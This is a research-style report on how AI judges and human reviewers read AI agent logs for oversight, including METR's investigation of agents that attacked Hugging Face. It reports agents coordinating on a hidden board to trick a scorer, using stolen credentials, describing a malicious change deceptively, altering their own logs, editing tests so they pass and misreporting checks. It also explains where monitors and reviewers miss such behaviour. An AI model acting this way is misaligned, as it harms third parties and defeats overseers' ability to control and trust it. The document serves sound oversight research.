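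A sample of this size also gives little information about f. When the model in Mohammadi's experiment checked every step, it flagged none of 100 clean runs. But Mohammadi reports that the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, which would produce about 3,600 false alarms in the company's logs. For half of the company's alarms to be right, f would have to be no more than about 0.09%. Showing that f is that low would take over 3,300 clean logs with no false alarms.

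Reporting only the share of faults that a judge finds can be just as misleading, since a judge that flags every log finds them all. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that a judge flags from the share it flags when the same runs contain a fault. A model that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome, but it also flagged about 45% of the clean versions of those runs, a difference of 39 percentage points.

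The company could also badly misjudge how common the behaviour is. The judge flags 2.1% of the logs, about twenty times the true rate of 0.1%. If r and f are known, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

But the result is very sensitive to errors in f. If the company believes f is 1.9% when it is actually 2%, it gets a rate of 0.21%, twice the true rate.

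The judge is still useful because it can save people time. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 70 hours to check the cited entries for all 2,088 alarms, compared with almost 67,000 hours to read 100,000 logs at forty minutes each.

A second judge could reduce the false alarms further. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, both would flag 81 real cases and about 40 false ones, so two-thirds of their joint alarms would be right. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because language models often share misunderstandings, as the Act·ONOMY results suggest. Averaging several judges, as CAISI does, or letting them vote, as in Transect, mainly removes occasional slips.

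The ten missed logs are the hardest to find. They are about one in 9,800 of the logs the judge did not flag, so a reviewer who read 500 of those would have about a 5% chance of finding one.

### AgentMonBench

In the studies so far, the reviewers knew what behaviour to look for. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of an agent's decisions a user should check. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each.

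- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from the document that describes a program and leave the program as it is. The model has to find important behaviour that the document no longer specifies.
- In SilentSwap, they leave the document alone and change five behaviours in the program, in ways that the existing tests don't detect. The model has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the developer objected to something the agent had done. The model has to name the decision that the developer should have been asked about and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

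Only FeedbackTrace involves reading logs. The other two parts test whether a model can compare a program with its description, which is also useful for oversight but is a different skill.

### How the correct answers were made

In SpecGAP, the 484 deleted requirements are the correct answers. A language model searched for the code behind each requirement twice, once with that requirement alone and once with all of them together. Reviewers then chose the better result or rewrote it.

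A model wrote each of the 500 changes in SilentSwap, along with a new test that passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. The researchers also ran each test with only the other four changes in place, to make sure it responded to the right change.

A model drafted the 100 FeedbackTrace answers, and human reviewers then reworded all of them and replaced the cited evidence in 36. Each answer describes the agent's decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. The developer's objection helped locate the decision, but the answer could include only facts from before the objection.

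A second reviewer then assessed the answers without seeing the first reviewer's judgements. The two agreed on 447 of 484 SpecGAP answers (92.4%), 468 of 500 SilentSwap answers (93.6%) and 93 of 100 FeedbackTrace answers (93.0%). Unlike Cohen's kappa, these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

FeedbackTrace is simpler than real use. Sun and colleagues kept a session only if they found just one decision in it that met their criteria, and they told the models that every session contained one. Most real sessions aren't known in advance to contain an important decision, and some will contain several. The benchmark also includes only decisions that a developer noticed, but a judge would be most valuable for the ones nobody noticed.

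### How the benchmark scores an answer

All nine measures run from 0 to 1.

| Part | Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Findings that match the deleted requirements, with half credit for partial matches and a penalty for extra findings |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | For the requirements found, a question to the user that would settle the matter |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Citing the right code, with half credit for the right file and either the right function or the right lines |
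| SilentSwap | Localization score | Citing the changed lines, with no credit unless the file and function are exact |
| SilentSwap | Localization correctness | Locating all five changes (1) or three or four (0.5) |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | Describing all five changes correctly (1) or four (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification-point alignment | Naming the same decision, effect and choice for the user (1), or the same decision incompletely (0.5) |
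| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Citing entries that prove the correct answer by themselves (1) or only support part of it (0.5) |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Citing at least one of the reference entries |

Ordinary software calculates localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate. Two LLM judges, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, each score the other six metrics, and the researchers average the two scores. On verification-point alignment, the judges' scores for the same model differed by almost 0.1 on average.

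### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

Sun and colleagues also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a rearranged form of a log for a model to read. Software builds the graph using fixed rules, without calling a language model.

1. The software splits the log into units of evidence. Each paragraph of the agent's messages is one unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text and its position in the log.
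2. It groups the units into behaviours. A behaviour consists of something the user asked for, the agent's actions in response and what the agent reported back. The software relies on explicit links in the record, such as the identifiers that connect a tool call to its result.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and draws arrows between tasks. One kind of arrow shows which task came next, and another shows that a task explicitly refers to an earlier one.
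4. It presents the tasks one at a time, with their behaviours in the original order. It labels the task at the end of the log "current" and the others "history".

The model then reads this version instead of the chronological log. For program code, a behaviour is a condition, an operation and a result. The groups are functions, and the arrows show which functions call or pass data to one another. The software ranks the files by relevance to the document. When the model opens a file, it also gets the functions directly connected to the relevant code.

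The entire date-test log would form a single behaviour, with one request, seven actions and one closing report. This grouping puts "all tests pass" next to the edit at step 6, but nothing marks the edit as unusual, so the model still has to identify it.

Each graph covers one log and keeps the original entries, so it can't join the beginning of one run to the end of another, as some behaviour models do. But it leaves out the system message at the start of the log. If that message contained a rule against editing tests, a model given only the graph would not receive that rule.

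### Results with and without the graph

The table compares direct reading with the graph for eight models on one main measure from each part.

| Model | Semantic F1 (SpecGAP) | Localization score (SilentSwap) | Verification-point alignment (FeedbackTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
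| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped most with locating changed code, where it raised scores by 0.15 on average. On real sessions, it raised verification-point alignment by only 0.05 on average. The highest alignment score was 0.518, from GLM-5.3 with the graph. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.513 by reading the log directly and slightly lower with the graph. Because partly right answers earned half credit, a score of 0.518 could mean that about half of the answers were fully right or that nearly all of them were partly right.

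Even the ranking at the top depends on the scorer. Qwen3.7-Max gave its highest alignment score to Terra without the graph. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so these scores probably understate the models' abilities.

A graph can also make models less accurate. The researchers adapted RepoGraph, an existing method that maps how the parts of a program refer to each other. Seven of the eight models scored lower on SpecGAP's semantic F1 with it than with direct reading.

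In a separate test, three models had to decide whether a session contained anything the user should check. Half of the 100 sessions did. The first figure in each pair is the share of those 50 sessions that the model flagged, and the second is the share of the other 50 that it flagged wrongly.

| Model | Direct reading | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 58% / 30% |
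| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 54% / 16% |

Luna found almost every important decision only because it flagged almost every session. GLM-5.3 with the graph did best, and 77% of the sessions it flagged contained an important decision. If only one session in twenty contained such a decision, that share would drop to about 15%.

When models failed on FeedbackTrace, the reference entries were always in the text they had received, as expected given that they received nearly the whole session. So the models had the entries but failed to identify them as important.

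Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex without the review reported that a check of an online service had passed. With the review, it found that every response had come from saved results and reported that the live connection was unverified. Codex attempted each task only once with the review and once without it. The review also included instructions on when to stop and what to check, so these cases don't show how much the graph itself contributed.

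### How accuracy changes with length

Models also find less of the evidence in longer logs. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by length. With direct reading, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had an average evidence hit rate of 0.667 on the shortest third (median about 9,500 tokens) and 0.422 on the longest third (median about 86,000 tokens). With the graph, the rate on the longest third rose to 0.530. Longer sessions may be harder for other reasons, so length may not explain the whole drop.

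*AgentProcessBench* (2026) asks models to judge every step of a log and to find the first error. On the longest quarter of the logs, their accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. A model gets the first error wrong if it wrongly flags any earlier step, and a long log has more steps that it could wrongly flag. Gemini's accuracy fell substantially with its thinking mode off but stayed relatively stable with it on.

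Length can matter even when runs are quite short. In *StepShield* (2026), an LLM judge's score for catching misbehaviour early was 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. The judge did slightly better with only the five preceding steps (0.59) than with all of them (0.55), which *StepShield* attributes to distraction by irrelevant early steps.

The seven-stage guide similarly recommends splitting long logs, but this can separate an edit from the failed test that prompted it. The best amount of context therefore depends on how far apart the relevant entries are, which the reviewer usually doesn't know in advance.

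Averages can also hide large differences between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on artificial logs of 2 to 64 turns in which the decisive information appeared halfway through. Average accuracy declined smoothly as the logs got longer, but no individual model followed that curve. Two models were almost perfect on short logs and barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short logs did not predict this drop.

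Evaluators therefore need to validate a judge on logs as long as those it will read in practice. This is difficult for the longest runs. The longest FeedbackTrace session had about 327,000 tokens, while the research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed had almost 13 million.

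## How were the logs of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack read?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

These figures come from METR's report of 26 August, which draws on about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had six days to examine them. Even if each log were only one million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

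### Who read the logs, and on what terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work on OpenAI's premises. The original agreement was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they finished on 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, how they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

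The investigators could request data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators could not rerun those agents to test why they acted as they did.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

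### Choosing the logs

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 logs and then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Logs picked this way can show how an attack developed, but not how common participation was, because they over-represent the agents that took part.

The logs were also far from complete. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the log of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the writer's log for only three of those. OpenAI later found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the logs contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

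For the third visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 logs with a text search for the board's address, whatever the agent had done there. These included agents that used the board but did not join the attack, so the investigators could now calculate the share that had joined, which was about 700 out of 1,200. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, so the share of all agents that joined was at most a few per cent.

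### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They had it go through all the logs twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. METR calls these searches "sweeps". The model looked for participation in the attack in one sweep, attempts to deceive people in another, and agents that thought of alerting a human in a third.

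In each sweep, Sol read the logs in chunks the size of a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the logs, and wrote up their conclusions.

By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. But the results ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from some of the sweeps.

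The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, as well as parts of many logs. Sol picked most of those parts, but the investigators chose some at random and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. A person was therefore unlikely to see anything else that Sol overlooked.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. The investigators grouped these into broader categories, then merged two of the categories because Terra was very unreliable at telling them apart.

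### From raw entries to published numbers

The figure of over 70,000 messages and files comes from 1.2 million entries on the board. About 87% of these entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. Software joined the fragments into about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 messages. The unclassified entries probably held a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files.

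Sol wrote most of the text patterns used for this count. METR is not fully confident that they work as designed, but the count doesn't depend on what any message meant.

A separate count of the messages recorded in agents' logs came to about 110,000. METR thinks this is too high, mainly because it seems to include messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test of completeness with the larger set of logs. They again drew 100 messages at random, and had Sol search for the tool call that wrote each one. It found the exact tool call for 93. It linked six more to an agent in the logs through evidence such as the agent's name, and could not trace the last one. (The categories in METR's breakdown add up to 101, apparently because one message appears twice.)

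METR concludes from this that the agents in its logs wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the logs capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The 93 exact matches are strong evidence because anyone with access can compare the message with the tool call. But one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over".

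Counting the attackers required more interpretation. Sol counted an agent as a participant if it attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

METR gives no error rate for this sweep, but other sweeps both raised false alarms and missed real cases. The sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. Another sweep missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. False alarms matter less when counting the agents that took part in the attack, because participation was common. If Sol wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 500 agents that did not take part, the count would be only about 25 too high.

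| Finding | How METR got it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| When each action happened | Times that appear in the logs, with estimates in between | Exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions |
| What type each message was | Text patterns | People looked at samples from each category |
| Who joined the attack | A sweep by Sol | No error rate reported |
| Why agents joined | Tags assigned by Sol | No detailed inspection |

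The checks were strongest for the findings that needed the least interpretation. In a larger test of the estimated times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

### Why the agents joined

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Many of the agents had decided that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to trick the scorer. Early accounts had said instead that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions.

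The main numbers behind this conclusion come from the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Sol read their logs and tagged every motive it found in the agents' reasoning.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
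| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the tags don't show which motive mattered more. Sol therefore also chose one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%.

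METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer. If Sol put 15 of the 100 agents in the wrong group, the true result could be a tie. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack before the busiest hour.

The investigators did not have time to inspect the tags carefully, so the word "seemed" in their conclusion matters. Elsewhere in their summary, they go further than the table by saying that agents joined partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". Only 21 of the 100 had that tag.

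### Where the reading went wrong

Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also described nonexistent differences between two sets of logs.

The investigators misread things too. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. When they had more complete logs, they learned that it was an agent's name.

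More seriously, Sol often described events from the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading. In one log, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as temporary diagnostics. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this description was deceptive.

The investigators then had another Sol agent review the case, which made the analysis worse. The reviewer suggested that the first write-up may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

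METR published the case as one of its strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The log entry itself was good evidence for this, since the description of the change did not match what it did.

Sol's credulity also casts doubt on METR's broader finding that agents only rarely seemed to want to hide from people. An overly charitable reader would reach that conclusion even if it were wrong. METR acknowledges that Sol's summaries may make the agents' reasoning look too innocent, and that its searches could have missed much clearer examples of agents wanting to hide.

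Sol's analysis also called for caution because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on Sol, and they had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted. The investigators did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. They also suggest that reading about agents colluding could have made Sol more likely to collude.

METR used Sol anyway because a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. This is a good reason, given how much there was to read. But METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. It is also less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident.

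People could not have read all the logs, but they could have labelled a small random sample of passages to roughly estimate the error rate of the most important sweeps.

### Gaps in the record

Most of the logs were missing a small part of what the agent had done, often because a reset of its computing environment had erased that part. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Agents had also altered entries in at least 96 of the logs, and a log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can change it.

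The investigators could detect some of the gaps in the agents' logs because the message board recorded some of the same events. Of the 100 messages they traced, two were on the board but missing from the writer's log, because resets had erased the periods when they were sent. The same agent wrote both, and it later reasoned about finding messages that it did not remember sending.

### Other accounts of the attack

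OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation, so the two are not independent. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI had already described the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August. Its account, as summarised in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), covers early May to 19 July. It includes an earlier incident inside OpenAI and an attack on the company's own systems that continued after the period METR covered.

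OpenAI and METR give the same explanation for why agents continued the attack when they knew it was out of scope. Both quote the same agent, which reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack. Because they cite the same evidence, their agreement adds little support for the explanation.

Hugging Face had separate records, but it also used AI to read them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events. A later company timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters.

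A group of outsiders then reconstructed part of the attack without access to either company's logs. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, is based on code the agents had left in public web links. Eight people wrote it, including three from Parse, a startup whose product the agents had tried to use in June. Over two weeks, the team collected the links, worked out hundreds of ways agents had encoded the code, and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of it.

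Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings, although it had not known about this list of links. The team released the recovered code, with credentials, personal details and information about Hugging Face's systems removed, so other people can check much of the team's work. They cannot do this with METR's reading of OpenAI's logs.

The recovered code shows what the agents intended to do, but not whether it ran or worked. Similarly, if the date-test log had kept its commands but lost its results, a reader would know that the agent meant to run the test three times, but not that it failed twice.

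Swarm traces describes the code as scripts that agents "tried to run". Some of its headings are just as careful, such as the one with the wording "attempted to remove traces of their work". Others describe acts as completed, such as searching Hugging Face's internal chat. A script written to search the chat would not be enough to establish that agents had searched it without a recorded result or confirmation from Hugging Face.

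The difference between 80,000 pieces of code and 17,600 recovered actions does not measure how much of the code failed to run, because agents may have saved the same script several times, one script can carry out many actions, and Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover.

The same problem can arise with complete logs. One agent on the message board promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. It hesitated, then wrote that it would keep the promise. METR notes that Sol's analysis does not make clear whether the agent did.

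### The access METR asked for

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide more data and allow further visits. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

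According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asked AI developers on 14 October 2026 to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access when it comes to future assessments.

Interviews help investigators interpret logs because staff know how the company recorded and selected them. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how its sets of logs had been put together. Disclosing the limits of the logs also matters. The 285 logs METR had on its second visit contained less than a third of the activity, which readers could not have guessed from the number of logs alone.

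The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Reuters reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

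OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

One of the four, Apollo Research, has published its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a set of logs was incomplete and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but would need other evidence to report that the logs were incomplete.

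## Do these aids make human reviewers better at finding problems?

Wider access to logs helps only if the people who get it can find the problems in them. Researchers have mostly tested the aids from the earlier sections on models or against benchmark answers. The few experiments that have counted the problems people find in an agent's work are small and mostly use short tasks.

### Three studies of one web agent

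The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and ran code through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Across the three tasks, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including 10 of 12 for the aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Most participants complained that the log was long or repetitive, and one said it was hard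 to go back to a point they had missed.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from finished runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and the second was a short text with citations. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

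For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full log and compared this interface with the existing one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
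| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, and conclude that the new interface made no meaningful difference. Their averages imply that people recognised the same number of wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from correct answers that people had rejected when using the old one.

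The confidence ratings also became less useful. With the old interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a manager could have used the ratings to decide which answers to check again. This difference disappeared with the new interface.

With only 24 wrong answers per interface, the true change in the share recognised could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of one interface. They knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas a person reviewing an agent's routine work may not be looking for any.

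### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

A reader of a raw log can notice small warnings without looking for them. For example, the agent may search for the same price four times and then use a number that appears in none of the results. A fluent summary would probably read "calculated the cost from the adult and youth prices". This is easier to follow, but it leaves out the cue that would have made the reader check. In the date-test log, the phrase "updated the test" similarly leaves out the failed run at step 5.

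Readers also tend to take a clear account as a sign that the work was sound. The new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed in its log to have met, even when the claim was false. These ticks looked like the results of a check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that they may have contributed to the false confidence, though they did not test the ticks separately from the rest of the interface.

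A summary can restore some cues. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays suggested more confidence than the results justified.

### Checking the result instead of the log

Looking at the agent's finished work doesn't avoid the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, a fault the standard checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

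Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal it. The researchers tracked how far participants got with each silent defect.

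| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways. The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came where people checked the work but didn't ask what could go wrong with this particular task. An evidence link would not help much there, because it takes readers to the entries behind a claim they have already decided to question. In another five cases, people had the revealing evidence on their screen and misread it.

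After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but their checks were also better targeted and they better recognised what the results meant. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat the result as suggestive.

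### What developers do in practice

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention while planning the work with the agent. Their attention fell as text streamed past during execution, and two looked away from the laptop. At the end they checked the spreadsheet rather than the code. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

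People can judge whether a spreadsheet is right without knowing the number of functions, so the first result is weak evidence of poor oversight. The second is more worrying, but with four people, one task and no comparison, the study can't show how common the decline is or whether the agent caused it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, and watched it work. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise the developers' approach as spot checks and rules of thumb.

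One of those rules was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This rule fails when an agent edits a test until it passes. The interviews don't show how often developers missed problems as a result, since people can't report problems they never noticed.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed pay more attention to an agent when the work is important or risky. Targeting spot checks this way is a sensible use of limited time, but it can miss an agent that misbehaves during a task that looks routine. One practitioner said in an interview that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

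*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time because overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The studies here are too short to test that claim. The paper's proposed remedies include a second human review for consequential actions, but this would help less if both reviewers started from the same reassuring summary.

### Watching an agent while it works

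A reviewer who reads a log after the run can't prevent anything in it, so some researchers have studied supervision during the run. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how often participants were exposed to problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct a visible one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening did not improve as much.

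These results suggest that planning prevents some problems but doesn't make people better at handling the rest. Participants' interviews and comments indicated that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement. Reviewers face the same difficulty at step 6 of the date-test log because it looks like ordinary maintenance.

People can also avoid harm by quickly stopping the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent, mostly because they often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This works when little is lost by stopping, and people can do it without understanding what went wrong. However, participants who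 concentrated on the agent's behaviour tended to overlook manipulative designs elsewhere on the page.

### Four ways to review a log

Reading a summary is the quickest method and gives the reviewer the least to question, while following evidence links gives the reviewer more to do. *HANSEL*, a tool by Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so the reviewer can try them out. In the 96 runs that the researchers labelled by hand, only 25% of the steps were needed to check the answer. The tool found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

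Fourteen people tried HANSEL and a baseline interface. On the tasks they completed correctly, they were faster with HANSEL and reported less effort. That comparison excludes the tasks they got wrong, so it can't show whether HANSEL helps people catch more errors.

The researchers' definition of evidence is also better suited to checking an agent's answer than its conduct. They excluded failed attempts because these do not support the final answer. The same rule could remove the failed test at step 5 of the date-test log, which would make the edit at step 6 look harmless.

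Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that when an agent claims an outcome, such as "all tests pass", the interface should link the claim to the action that verified it, or mark the claim if there is no such action. Marking unverified claims would draw attention to checks missing from the log, which ordinary links can't do. They also recommend showing which planned steps have no matching action and which actions have no matching planned step.

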